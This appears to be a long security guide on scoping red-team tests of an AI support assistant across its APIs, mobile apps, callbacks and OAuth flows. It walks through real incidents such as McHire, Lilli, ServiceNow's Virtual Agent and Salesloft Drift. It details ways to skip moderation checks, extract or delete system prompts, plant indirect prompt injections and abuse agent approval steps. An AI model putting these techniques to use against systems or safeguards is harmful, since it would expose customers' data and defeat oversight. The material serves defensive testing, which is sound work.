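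The application might still overlook an address notation or follow a redirect it should have refused. In that case, an egress proxy, a separate program through which all outgoing requests must pass, can block the connection. The MCP guidance recommends considering one, and a firewall can do a similar job. A proxy or firewall is probably the most reliable of these defences for the shop because it doesn't depend on the notification tool's code.

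None of this stops the shop from sending order data to the attacker's own public server. A list of permitted domains can prevent this, although EchoLeak and ForcedLeak both got around such a list. The shop could instead let business customers register an address in their account settings and give the notification tool only the customer's ID. An injected email could then trigger an update but not control where it goes.

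The testers need their own public server and a harmless page inside the shop's test network. They shouldn't use the real metadata service, because a successful test would put working credentials in their logs.

| Address the testers supply | The system passes if |
|---|---|
| The internal page, in several notations | The page's log stays empty |
| Their own server, which redirects to the internal page | The page's log stays empty |
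| A domain that switches from their server to the internal page | The page's log stays empty |
| Their own server, through an injected email | No order data arrives there |

As with uploaded files, an error message in the chat doesn't rule out the flaw, and the request may already have changed something on an internal service.

### What A2A and MCP require

In the A2A protocol, an agent that accepts a long task can notify the client, the program that gave it the task, at a URL the client supplies. The protocol's documentation, which predates the current version, 1.0, warns that agents should not trust these URLs blindly. A malicious client could aim the notifications at internal services or use many agents to flood an outside company with traffic.

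The documentation recommends a list of trusted domains where feasible, limits on outgoing traffic and a check that the client controls the URL. In this check, the agent sends a random value to the URL and starts notifications only if the receiver responds correctly, for instance by sending the value back. Svix, which sells webhook delivery, points out that A2A doesn't have this check built in. Each developer has to add it, so testers can't assume that every agent that supports A2A has it.

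The exchange mainly protects third parties. An attacker who supplies their own server will easily pass it and receive the data. The scope should also forbid testers from entering another company's address, because the shop's server would send requests to a company that never agreed to the test.

MCP's current specification, version 2026-07-28, tightens the rules for authorization, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Its SSRF guidance mostly covers the login process. A server that requires a login sends the MCP client an address for the login details, and a malicious server can send an internal address. The guidance requires clients that run on a company's servers to consider this risk and take suitable measures. It recommends specific measures, such as blocking private addresses, but does not require them.

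The researcher felixbillieres reports that the official MCP SDKs for Python and TypeScript fetched such an address without checking that it was on the same domain as the server. If that is right, the shop could be exposed as soon as someone connects it to an untrusted MCP server, before the model calls any tools. Testers can run their own MCP server that supplies the internal page's address, and the page's log should stay empty in this test too.

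### Where a login code goes

OAuth uses a different kind of callback URL. When an employee connects the assistant to a mailbox, this happens:

1. The shop's server sends the employee's browser to the mail service with a redirect address, the callback URL to which the employee should return.
2. The employee logs in and approves the connection.
3. The mail service sends the browser to the redirect address with a temporary code.
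4. The shop's server exchanges the code for an access token, which lets the assistant use the mailbox.

An attacker can send the employee a login link with a different redirect address. If the mail service accepts that address, the browser delivers the code to the attacker. A service that accepts any address starting with "https://shop.example" would also accept "https://shop.example.attacker.example", which belongs to someone else. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires login servers to compare the whole address with one the application registered beforehand.

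MCP also requires PKCE, a method in which the application creates a secret for each login and must present it when exchanging the code. An attacker who intercepts only the code can't exchange it without the secret. PKCE offers less protection when the attacker wrote the login link, because the attacker may have created the secret too.

Exact matching can also fail if the attacker's address is on the list. The MCP guidance describes this risk for a proxy server that connects many applications to one outside service. The proxy uses a single identity with that service, which records the user's approval of that identity in a browser cookie. An attacker registers an application with the proxy under their own redirect address and sends the user a login link. When the user opens the link, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the approval page. The proxy then sends a code to the attacker's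 address, which exactly matches the registered one.

To prevent this, the proxy must ask the user to approve each new application before contacting the outside service. The approval page must show the application's name, the permissions it requests and its redirect address.

The guidance also requires a random "state" value for each login. The proxy stores the value for the user's browser and accepts a code only if it comes back with the same value. Each value should work only once and expire soon, for example after ten minutes. The proxy must not store the value until the user has approved the application, because otherwise an attacker could craft a link that bypasses the approval page.

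The shop's testers can check every redirect address the shop has registered, including old ones whose domains may have expired. They can call the shop's callback URL with the state value missing, altered or reused, and the server should reject each request without connecting a mailbox. They may not test how the mail service compares redirect addresses, because another company runs that server. If the shop runs its own login server for the mobile app, they can send it a redirect address with one character changed, a subdomain added or a path appended, and the server should refuse to send a code in every case.

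## The web and mobile APIs behind the chat window

The shop's web chat and mobile app both send each question to the server in an HTTP request. A tester can copy one of these requests into a short script and send it again without opening the chat. The server receives an address, some headers and a body, and cannot reliably determine which program produced them. A script can therefore send anything that the web page or app would block.

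Many people already use chat products this way. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to products such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek into APIs for other software. It traced 1,588 paths from these APIs to a language-model service. On 83.2% of the paths, the project sent requests straight to the product's server instead of operating its web page or official app. Half of the paths rebuilt the prompts or conversation history that the product expected. The study covered only projects that repackage access, so its figures don't show how many chat products allow this kind of access.

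Support assistants attract the same use. *Protecting against token theft*, from the web hosting company Vercel, describes Chipotlai Max, a coding tool that comes with a program for sending its requests to the support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle. A law professor told Gizmodo, in *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens*, that this use doesn't meaningfully affect Chipotle's costs. The shop could lose more because its assistant can issue refunds. Vercel points out that people who use such a program log in to the program rather than the company's server. The company therefore has to check every call that arrives.

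### Checks that exist only in the client

Suppose the app's request contains the question, the customer's number, the model name, a maximum answer length and the system prompt. A tester can change one of these at a time, resend the request and see whether the server rejects it.

In *LM-Scout*, Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues (2025) did this by hand with 181 Android apps that use language models. They got around at least one restriction in 127 of them (70%).

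| Restriction | Apps that had it | Apps in which it failed | How the researchers got around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit on questions | 68 | 63 | Sent a longer question straight to the server |
| Maximum answer length in the request | 13 | 13 | Raised the number |
| Shortened answers for people who haven't paid | 6 | 6 | Read the full answer in the recorded traffic |
| Payment for further questions | 115 | 95 | Used several methods, such as requesting new guest accounts |
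| Separate moderation model | 8 | 4 | Left out the request to that model |
| System prompt added by the app | 24 | 22 | Read it in the request |

In the five apps whose question limit held, the server checked the length itself. The moderation failures had a similar cause. Those apps got a verdict on the question from a moderation model, then decided on the phone whether to send the question on. If the shop's injection filter worked like this, a script could skip it.

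A customer who can read the system prompt in a request can also delete it, including the sentence about refunds above 50 euros. The shop can prevent this by adding the prompt on the server, but the model may still reveal it. Ibrahim and colleagues extracted 34 of 58 server-side prompts by asking the model specially worded questions. The prompt should therefore contain no secrets. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) found API keys or other credentials in 1.6% of leaked prompts. For example, a popular travel planner's prompt contained its key for a map service.

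Model choice needs the same treatment. In one app that Ibrahim and colleagues examined, the system prompt told the model to present itself as GPT-4, while the request specified the cheaper GPT-3.5. If the shop's server accepts any model name it receives, an attacker could pick an older model that follows injected instructions more readily. Testers can send a request that names a model the app never uses. The server should ignore the name or reject the request.

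The customer's number is the most damaging field for the server to trust. The server should ignore it and rely on the verified login token instead. To test this, testers keep their own token and enter the number of a second test account.

Some developers have the app sign or encrypt its requests. Ibrahim and colleagues found this in 25 apps. For 11 of them, they wrote scripts that called the app's own functions to produce valid tokens, without having to work out how the tokens were made. Such tokens are much weaker evidence of who sent a request than a webhook signature is, because an attacker owns the phone that runs the app. Ibrahim and colleagues consider tamper protection a useful addition but want the server to enforce every restriction.

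### Asking for another customer's conversation

Anna opens an old conversation in the shop's app, and the app sends this request with her login token:

`GET /api/v2/conversations/48213`

The server checks that the token is valid, finds conversation 48213 and returns it. Anna then changes the number to 48214 and receives a conversation in which Ben gave the assistant his address. This is broken object-level authorization, because the server never checked that the conversation belonged to Anna. McHire, a hiring chatbot for McDonald's restaurants, had this kind of flaw in 2025.

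A test for it needs two accounts, both of which belong to the testers:

1. Log in as Ben, mention a distinctive phrase in the chat, upload a file and record every request.
2. Resend each request with Anna's token, but keep Ben's conversation and file numbers.
3. Send the same requests with numbers that don't exist, and compare the responses.
4. Log in as Ben again and check that his conversation and file are unchanged.

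The server passes if Anna gets the same response for Ben's numbers as for the invented ones, and Ben can still open his own data. The testers should repeat the requests without a token and with an expired one.

They also need to try requests that write data. If Anna can add a message to Ben's conversation, the model will read her text the next time Ben asks something, which gives her an indirect prompt injection without an email or file. Long random conversation numbers don't replace the check, because Anna may find Ben's number in a shared link or a log.

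HackerOne's API checklist includes two related flaws. The first lets users change restricted properties in a record they are allowed to edit, so the testers can add a field such as a refund limit when Anna edits her own record and see whether the API accepts it. The second lets users call functions meant for staff, which the testers can check by trying to approve a refund as Anna.

The assistant needs a similar test, in which the testers use Anna's chat to ask about Ben's order by its number. If the assistant reveals the order but the endpoint refuses it, the order-lookup tool is probably using an account that can access every customer's data. If the assistant refuses but the endpoint returns the order, testers who used only the chat window would have wrongly concluded that Ben's data was safe.

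### What the mobile app adds

The API version that the shop keeps running for old apps may not check who owns a conversation, even if the current version does. The testers should therefore run the two-account test against every version that still responds. Withdrawing an app doesn't shut down its server. Ibrahim and colleagues found two apps that were no longer in Google's app store but whose endpoints still worked.

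Old app packages can also contain working keys. The University of Vienna's *Distinguished Paper Award ACM CCS 2025* describes a paper on 10,331 Android and iOS apps. Developers had often removed a secret from later versions of an app but forgotten to revoke it, so anyone with the earlier package could still use it.

Apps often let people ask a few questions before they create an account. The server gives each installation a guest token and counts the questions asked with it. In some apps, Ibrahim and colleagues could repeat the request for a guest token without limit, and each new token came with a new allowance of questions. An attacker could do the same at the shop to get unlimited attempts at an injection, so the testers should check whether limits survive a reinstallation.

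The phone's push service issues another device token, an address the shop uses to send notifications. If the shop doesn't detach this token when a customer logs out, the next person to use the phone may receive the previous customer's messages. The testers can log in as Anna, log out, log in as Ben on the same phone and then trigger a reply to Anna. No part of that reply should reach the phone. Even on Anna's own phone, a notification may show an address or an order on the locked screen. The shop would be safer announcing only that there is a new reply and letting the app fetch the text after login.

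A deep link opens a particular screen in an app. One of the shop's links might open the chat with a question already filled in. An attacker could put their own text in such a link and email it to a customer. If the app submitted the text automatically, the assistant would process it under the customer's login. The app should show the text and wait for the customer to send it.

Some deep links start with a custom prefix, such as "shop://", instead of a web address. Another app on an Android phone can register the same prefix, so a login code in such a link could reach the wrong recipient, as it could with a badly checked OAuth redirect. *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) shows a custom prefix in one app's settings and reports that other apps allowed unencrypted connections, over which someone on the same network could read health questions.

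### Recording traffic and opening the app

Testers record what an app sends by routing the phone's traffic through a proxy and installing the proxy's certificate on the phone so it can decrypt the requests. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 444 iPhone apps in *Mind your key*. A tester typed a fixed question into each app, and their software saved the requests and responses that contained it. Some apps ignored the phone's proxy settings, so the researchers sent all the phone's traffic through a VPN instead. They captured traffic from 427 apps in total.

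If an app uses certificate pinning, it accepts only one particular certificate, and the proxy can't read its traffic. The shop can save its testers days of work by giving them a build without pinning. The testers should still compare that build with the public app, in case the two connect to different servers.

Testers can convert an Android package into fairly readable code and search it for server addresses, keys and hidden functions. Apple encrypts the apps in its store, so the shop should supply an unencrypted build of its iPhone app. Searching for known key formats doesn't find every secret. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in detecting Secrets in Android Apps* (2025), a language model found secrets that earlier tools had missed in the same apps, including an OpenAI key.

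Recorded traffic can expose keys that a search of the app's package misses, because an app can disguise a key in its code or receive it from the server only after it starts. Ibrahim and colleagues built a tool that analyzed both the package and the traffic and wrote its own attack scripts. Keys in the package led to 65 scripts, and recorded traffic led to another 61. Of those 61, 13 used keys that the package search had missed.

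A key in a package may no longer work, and somebody has to try it to find out. Gao and colleagues sent one request per credential, asked for as little output as possible and did not open any user data. The shop's testers can follow the same limits when they try the shop's keys. If they find a key that belongs to another company, they should report it without trying it.

### How common the flaws are

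Cybernews, a news site with its own research team, searched a much larger set of Android apps, as TechRadar's *Shock report claims Android apps have leaked over 730TB of user data* describes. Its result looks very different from that of the automated tool:

| Study | Apps | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 444 iPhone apps with AI features that testers could use without paying | Recorded and replayed traffic | 282 (64%) exposed a credential or an open server |
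| Ibrahim and colleagues, automated tool | 2,950 Android apps, selected mainly by their descriptions | Searched packages, recorded traffic and ran attack scripts | 120 (4%) gave unrestricted access to a model |
| Cybernews | 38,630 Android apps that advertise AI features | Searched packages | 72% contained at least one hard-coded secret |

The 4% is a lower bound. The tool counted an app only if it completed the whole attack by itself, and when it failed, the reason was usually that it couldn't reach the chat screen. When the researchers opened the chat screen by hand for 40 more apps, the tool succeeded in 18.

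The 64% is harder to interpret. Almost half of those 282 apps exposed a JSON Web Token, a signed token that can state who the user is and when the token expires. An app has to send some token, so seeing one in your own traffic is a flaw only if a script can use it without effective limits. Gao and colleagues found tokens valid for up to 100 years and servers that accepted expired ones. A third of the 282 apps had servers that required no credential, and 19% sent a plain API key. The researchers confirmed full access in 146 apps, a third of the whole sample, which is probably the best figure for a company that wants to know how often such an attack works.

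Three months after Ibrahim and colleagues warned the developers, 28% of the vulnerable apps had been fixed. They report that the other 72% remained exploitable but elsewhere break down only 66 remaining cases, so the repair rate is uncertain. One developer overlooked their message for months and replied after attackers had caused financial losses.

The Cybernews figure depends on what counts as a secret. According to SC Media's *Android AI apps expose millions of files due to hardcoded secrets*, over 81% of the secrets found related to Google's cloud, including its API keys. Quokka's *Hundreds of Thousands of Mobile Apps May Now Be Exposing AI Access* explains that Google used to tell developers to put such keys in their apps, because the keys only identified a project for billing, which means many of the developers in the 72% were following Google's instructions.

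Those keys can still be dangerous. If someone enables Google's Gemini models in the same cloud project, an old key for maps may start to work for Gemini too. ThaiCERT's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Android Apps Expose Gemini AI Access* (2026) reports that the security company CloudSEK found 32 such keys in 22 popular apps. A tester who rightly dismissed the shop's map key two years ago would need to recheck it after the shop enabled Gemini.

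### The Chat & Ask AI database

Many mobile apps read and write directly to a cloud database such as Google's Firebase, without a server of their own in between. Rules in the database control who can see what. A test of the assistant's own server would miss this database.

Codeway's app Chat & Ask AI gives users access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Codeway claims the app has more than 50 million users. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that a researcher who goes by Harry could make himself an authenticated user of the app's Firebase storage and read other people's chats. Harry says the storage held 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, and he analysed a sample of a million. Some users had asked about suicide. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) adds that data from Codeway's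 other apps was exposed, and that Codeway reportedly fixed all the apps within hours.

This flaw is similar to the one in Anna's request, but on a far larger scale. Letting every authenticated user read the data doesn't protect it if anyone can become an authenticated user.

Harry reportedly found Firebase misconfigurations in 103 of 200 iPhone apps (52%). MrBruh's *1.4 Billion user records exposed by insecure Firebase instances* tested about 800,000 Firebase databases behind Android apps and found 11,126 vulnerable (1.4%). Harry's much smaller sample may have concentrated on apps likely to have the problem, so his figure isn't a reliable estimate for AI apps in general.

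The shop's testers can take the database's address from the app package, register a new user and try to read a record they created with their other test account. If registration is closed, they can try without logging in. Reading one record is enough to prove the flaw, so they have no reason to download customers' chats as Harry did.

### ServiceNow's integration endpoint

ServiceNow sells software with which large organisations handle support requests and other internal work. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, has an API through which employees can reach it from Slack or Microsoft Teams. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that an outsider could use this API to act as any employee and start AI agents. The flaw, CVE-2025-12420, combined several weaknesses:

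1. An outside service identified itself with a fixed secret, and ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to all its customers.
2. The service named the employee by email address. The API linked the conversation to that employee's account without asking for a password or a second factor.
3. A message could call an internal workflow that starts AI agents. An agent ran with the employee's permissions as long as it was active, even if nobody had made it available in any chat.

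Costello impersonated an administrator and had a preinstalled agent create a new account with administrator rights. The agent asked for confirmation before each step, but sent its questions to an address that an attacker couldn't read. Costello simply waited about ten seconds and sent a message telling it to proceed. Asking for approval is useless if whoever made the request can also approve it. At the shop, an employee should approve large refunds through a separate login.

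AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later, ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts, according to The Hacker News' *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform* (2026), which found no evidence of attacks. The public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), is dated 12 January 2026.

ServiceNow replaced the secret and removed the agent that Costello had used. AppOmni warns that customers may have built integrations with the same weaknesses, and it recommends switching off unused agents and requiring a second factor to link accounts. AppOmni sells protection for ServiceNow, and its claim that this is the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found is hard to check, but its account of the attack is detailed enough to be convincing.

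A tester who used Virtual Agent only through the normal chat would already have been logged in, so they would never have reached the faulty step. The scope should therefore include the endpoint where each messaging service delivers its messages, and list every active agent, whether or not it is available in a chat window.

### The same attack by every route

In a parity test, testers send the same attack through every route to the assistant and record where the results differ. Permiso's comparison of Copilot in Outlook and Teams was an informal parity test. HackerOne's web checklist includes checking alternative channels for weaker authentication, but a parity test also compares what the assistant does after login.

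Suppose the shop has opened a public API for business customers and also answers questions on a messaging service. The testers try 20 times by each route to get a refund for an undamaged cup, and then request another customer's conversation. They use accounts with equal rights, identical orders and the same wording. Invented results might look like this:

| Route | How the server identifies the customer | Did the input filter run? | Refunds in 20 attempts | Other customer's conversation |
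|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web chat | Login token | Yes | 0 | Refused |
| Current mobile API | Login token | Yes | 0 | Refused |
| Last year's mobile API | Login token | No | 8 | Returned |
| Public API | API key | No | 1 | Refused |
| Messaging service | Phone number in the message | Yes | 0 | Refused |

Last year's API clearly behaves differently from the web chat. If the two were equally secure, a gap of eight refunds to none would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time. The single refund through the public API doesn't show that this route is weaker than the web chat, since the next 20 attempts might reverse the order. The public API still fails the test, and the missing filter is a difference regardless of the refund counts.

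The messaging service has the best results in the table but may have the most serious flaw. The server accepts the phone number in the message as genuine, so the testers need to check whether they can send a message with someone else's number directly to the shop's endpoint. They can do this with two test accounts, without attacking the messaging company's servers.

To explain a difference between routes, testers need to see what reached the model through each one. A messaging service may shorten a long text, and an old endpoint may still use last year's system prompt or an older model. The record should include the final text sent to the model, the model version, the available tools and any tool calls.

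Some differences between routes are deliberate. For example, the shop may allow business customers to ask longer questions, and the testers can note who decided this. Identical results don't prove that the assistant is safe, because every route may share the same flaw. After a fix, the testers should repeat the attack through all five routes, because a developer who fixes the current API may forget the one that last year's app still uses.

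## What happened when surfaces went untested

Suppose a criminal has read customers' conversations through last year's API, and the shop's manager asks why the red team never warned about it. If the scope left the API out, the shop needs a better scope. If the testers had permission to attack the API and missed the flaw, a better scope would have changed nothing. Before anyone blames a scope for an incident, they need to know what happened before it:

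| Class | Before the incident | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Surface excluded | A test took place, but its scope left out the part that failed | The scope |
| Included but missed | Testers had permission to attack that part and didn't find the flaw | The method, the time or the testers |
| Never tested | Nobody tested the system at all | Order a test |
| Test history unknown | The public record doesn't settle the question | Find the old scope and report |

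The shop can check whether the API was tested by reading last year's scope and report. Outsiders rarely see either document. Even if the scope excluded the API, that doesn't prove the exclusion caused the exposure, because testers might have missed the flaw anyway.

### McHire

More than 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through the website McHire, according to Computing's *McDonald’s AI hiring bot exposed 64 million applicants’ details*. Applicants chat with Olivia, a bot made by Paradox.ai, which collects their contact details and preferred shifts and gives them a personality test. In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined the site for a few hours. Stahie (2025) writes in *McHire.com* that Olivia's ridiculous answers had made them curious about its security.

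Restaurant owners log in to McHire through McDonald's single sign-on, but SecurityWeek's *McDonald’s Chatbot Recruitment Platform Exposed 64 Million Job Applications* describes a separate sign-in page for Paradox.ai's own staff. Carroll and Curry entered "123456" as both the username and the password and became administrators of a test restaurant whose employees all worked for Paradox.ai. They could watch conversations between applicants and the bot and intervene at certain stages.

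The researchers also applied for a job and noticed that an internal API fetched applicants' data by number. Their own number was about 64,185,742. When they lowered it, the API returned another applicant's name and contact details, because it had the same broken object-level authorization as the endpoint that showed Anna Ben's conversation. The response also contained a token they could have used to log in as that applicant and read the raw chat.

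Carroll and Curry reported both flaws at 5:46 p.m. Eastern time on 30 June, according to Communications of the ACM's *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today*. McDonald's replied 38 minutes later, and by 7:31 p.m. the password no longer worked. The companies confirmed the next day that they had fixed both flaws.

The headline figure of 64 million applicants comes from the size of that applicant number. Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) reports that the researchers downloaded seven chat records, five of which contained a candidate's name, email address, phone number and IP address. It also states that, apart from the researchers, nobody had logged in to the test account since 2019.

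The two accounts are compatible, since the company describes the records the researchers opened, while the researchers describe those they could have opened. But Paradox.ai also writes that most of the chat records didn't belong to a candidate. If that is right, and each number stands for one chat record, fewer than half of the 64 million numbers belonged to a candidate. The company has an obvious interest in a low figure, but the researchers didn't count the people either.

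### What Paradox.ai's penetration tests covered

Paradox.ai admits that none of its penetration tests had found the issue. Krebs on Security (2025) describes the tests as annual, so McHire had been tested. But neither Paradox.ai nor the reports in SecurityWeek, Krebs on Security and Communications of the ACM give the scope of those tests.

The testers may have received only an applicant's view of the site and a restaurant owner's login, which would have put the staff sign-in page out of scope. Or they may have had permission to attack everything and never tried the password or changed the number. Both flaws were so easy to find that an exclusion seems somewhat more likely, but this is weak evidence because testers with few days and many endpoints do miss easy flaws. McHire's test history remains unknown, so the case can't prove that narrow scopes cause leaks.

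The case shows how part of a system can go unprotected when neither of two companies takes responsibility for it. Adam Pilton, a cybersecurity advisor, told Communications of the ACM that failures with default passwords often occur because the client and the vendor each expect the other to deal with them. McDonald's could have tested its own single sign-on thoroughly without testing the account, which was outside that system.

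Security certificates didn't close this gap. Paradox.ai announced in February 2019 that it had passed audits for ISO 27001 and SOC 2, two widely used security standards, but it later told Krebs on Security that its contractors did not have to meet its internal standards at the time. Krebs also found that malware had stolen hundreds of passwords from a Paradox.ai developer's device in June 2025. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large clients. Paradox.ai says few of the stolen passwords still worked. An attacker with a working password would not have needed either of the flaws Carroll and Curry found, and an API test would not have uncovered the theft.

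### Lilli

Lilli is the internal AI assistant of the consultancy McKinsey, whose staff use it to search the firm's documents and discuss their work. CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, set its own AI agent on Lilli on 28 February 2026. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes the attack:

1. The agent found Lilli's API documentation on the open internet. It listed more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no login.
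2. One of these endpoints saved users' search queries in a database. The server handled the text of each query safely but copied the names of the data fields straight into its database command. An attacker could therefore add commands of their own, a flaw called SQL injection.
3. The database's error messages repeated the field names. Over 15 attempts, the agent used these messages to work out the structure of the command, until the server returned live data.
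4. The agent then used a second flaw, broken object-level authorization, to read individual employees' search histories.

CodeWall claims that this took two hours and gave access to 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. The agent could also write to the same database, which held Lilli's system prompts. With a single request, an attacker could have changed the instructions Lilli followed when answering every consultant, without installing any software.

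McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms a vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. An investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data or confidential client information. According to ig.technology, McKinsey also said it stored the underlying files separately and they were never at risk.

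These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), the security analyst Edward Kiledjian distinguishes between the data an attacker could have reached, the data CodeWall's agent opened and the data it took. CodeWall's large numbers mostly describe data an attacker could have reached. McKinsey's denial covers only access to client information, so it leaves open whether the agent read employees' messages about other matters.

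Kiledjian considers the flaw credible but points out that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of its figures, which may be row counts from the database. That would help explain why CodeWall describes the 57,000 accounts as every employee on the platform but puts McKinsey's workforce at about 43,000. The higher count probably includes people who have left.

Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration tests had missed the flaw for more than two years. Price wasn't involved in those tests and didn't describe their scope, and McKinsey's statement doesn't mention them.

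If Price is right, a competent team could have had this endpoint in scope and still missed the flaw. CodeWall also ran ZAP, a widely used free scanner, against Lilli, and ZAP didn't find the injection. Kiledjian explains that most testing tools vary the values in a request and ignore the field names.

The missing login checks are harder to explain that way. A tester with the API documentation can call all 200 endpoints without a token in an afternoon and see which ones accept the requests. Perhaps earlier tests excluded the API, or McKinsey added the open endpoints after the last test. Lilli's test history is also unknown.

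It is also unclear whether CodeWall had permission. Price regards McKinsey's public disclosure policy as explicit authorization. Digital Health Insights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (2026) places the attack within McKinsey's disclosure programme, which covers designated systems. Kiledjian found no confirmation that Lilli was one of them.

### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It connects to each company's Salesforce records, so Drift's servers stored OAuth tokens that gave access to many companies' data. Attackers stole these tokens in 2025. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the theft may have affected, according to The Hacker News (2025).

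Mandiant's investigation, published on the *Trust Center* of Drift's owner, Salesloft, traced the attack back to March. From then until June, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services environment and took customers' tokens.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. The attackers searched this data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services, which suggests that they were planning further break-ins. On 9 August, they also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce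 revoked the Salesforce tokens on 20 August.

Salesloft says the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift, according to SecurityWeek. This is only partly convincing, since the attackers took the tokens from Drift's own cloud environment. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account. According to the investigators' final summary, the attackers searched for secrets, and Salesloft later replaced secrets it found in its code. The attackers may therefore have used a key in the code to get from GitHub to the cloud environment, but Salesloft doesn't say so.

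Salesloft's website now lists yearly penetration tests by an outside company but doesn't specify whether they covered Drift, GitHub or the stored tokens before the theft, so the test history is also unknown here. The same is probably true of EchoLeak, since public accounts mostly cover the attack and its fix.

Customers could not have prevented the theft by widening the scope of their own tests, because that scope could not have included Salesloft's GitHub account. But their testers could have found out what a stolen token would give access to. If the chatbot's token could read every support case, and employees had pasted passwords into those cases, the testers could have reported both problems without touching Salesloft's servers.

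Testers could also have checked whether the token worked from unfamiliar IP addresses. Drift's genuine traffic came from a known set of addresses, while some of the attackers' traffic came through Tor, a network that hides where a connection starts. If the shop gives its photo service a token for the customer database, testers can try that token from an unlisted address. The system passes if the database refuses the request.

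### An attack that needed only the chat

Attackers didn't need to talk to Drift's chatbot to steal its tokens. In contrast, a law firm reports on Mondaq that its team took complete control of a consumer assistant's backend environment during a test, using only the product's chat. The firm is describing its own service and doesn't name the product, so outsiders can't check the result.

This test still suggests that testers can find serious damage without trying every entry point. A single entry point can expose everything behind it if the agent has powerful tools. This team also had permission to continue from the chat into the backend. If the scope had allowed only typing messages and reading replies, the test would have ended at its first success. The shop's scope should therefore specify both where testers may start and how far they may go after an injection works.

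The result doesn't make the other entry points redundant, since a chat test of McHire's bot would not have guessed the staff password.

### What Microsoft found when it widened its bounty scope

The clearest evidence about excluded surfaces comes from bug bounties, in which a company pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. Microsoft used to define a separate scope for each eligible product or service. *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (Microsoft, 2025) explains that since December 2025 all of the company's online services qualify by default, including new ones from the day of their release. A critical flaw in third-party or open-source code also qualifies if it directly and demonstrably affects those services.

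Since then, Microsoft has received more than 300 additional reports and paid more than $800,000 for flaws that would not have earned a bounty before, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. Those payments were about 4% of the more than $20 million Microsoft awarded over the year, although the new rule applied for only part of that time.

These figures support the view that a scope boundary affects what people look for, or at least what they write up, but they don't prove that the old scopes caused exposures. The 300 reports may include invalid ones, and researchers could already report such flaws without payment. Microsoft's bounty programme also covers far more than AI, and the total grew partly because the number of rewarded researchers rose from 344 to 562.

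On the day of the change, Microsoft also opened a bounty for its Agent Framework, software for building agents. The rules exclude attacks that require write access to the storage where an agent saves its progress (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft reasonably treats that storage as trusted, because a customer normally sets it up and controls who can write there. But the most alarming weakness alleged in Lilli was a writable database behind the assistant. A company that builds an agent on this framework has to include the storage in its own red-team scope, since the bounty won't pay for those attacks.

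Vendors' systems are another common exclusion. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) excludes flaws in its vendors' non-federal systems from its disclosure policy and tells researchers to report them to the vendor. A similar rule at McDonald's would have excluded Paradox.ai's sign-in page. When a vendor's systems are excluded, somebody has to ask the vendor what its own testers covered.

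### How much of an AI system do companies test?

Public incidents can't show how often a narrow scope leads to harm. Flaws that a well-scoped test finds in time usually stay in private reports, and excluded endpoints that nobody attacks are not reported publicly. Surveys could help, but most come from companies that sell security products or tests, and they generally cover broader topics.

BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) reports on a survey of more than 100 security leaders by SandboxAQ, a security vendor. In the survey, 79% of organisations used AI in production but only 28% had carried out a full AI-specific security assessment, so at least 51% used AI without one. Some of them may have run a partial test, but the figures suggest that systems nobody has properly tested are a bigger problem than gaps in the scope of tests.

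HackerOne, which sells AI red teaming and runs bug bounty programmes, asked companies in a survey what share of their AI systems they test. It reports a 28-point gap between the growth of AI deployment and security coverage, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Organisations that tested at least 91% of their AI systems were 16% less likely to report an AI-related incident.

That difference is hard to interpret. Companies that test more should also find more vulnerabilities, and HackerOne counted attacks and vulnerabilities together, so the real benefit could be larger than 16%. But companies that test nearly everything are probably more careful in general. A company could also count its assistant as tested after an afternoon of trying jailbreaks in the chat window.

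HackerOne's bounty data has a similar limit. Its press release says that 1,121 customer programmes included AI in their scope in 2025, up 270% from the year before. In HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report*, the same number covers programmes with AI in scope or with a valid AI report, so a programme that never mentioned AI could be counted because a researcher found an AI flaw. The report attributes 65% of the increase in valid AI reports to security problems, but that category combines prompt injection, manipulated models and exposed endpoints, so it doesn't show how many researchers looked beyond the prompt.

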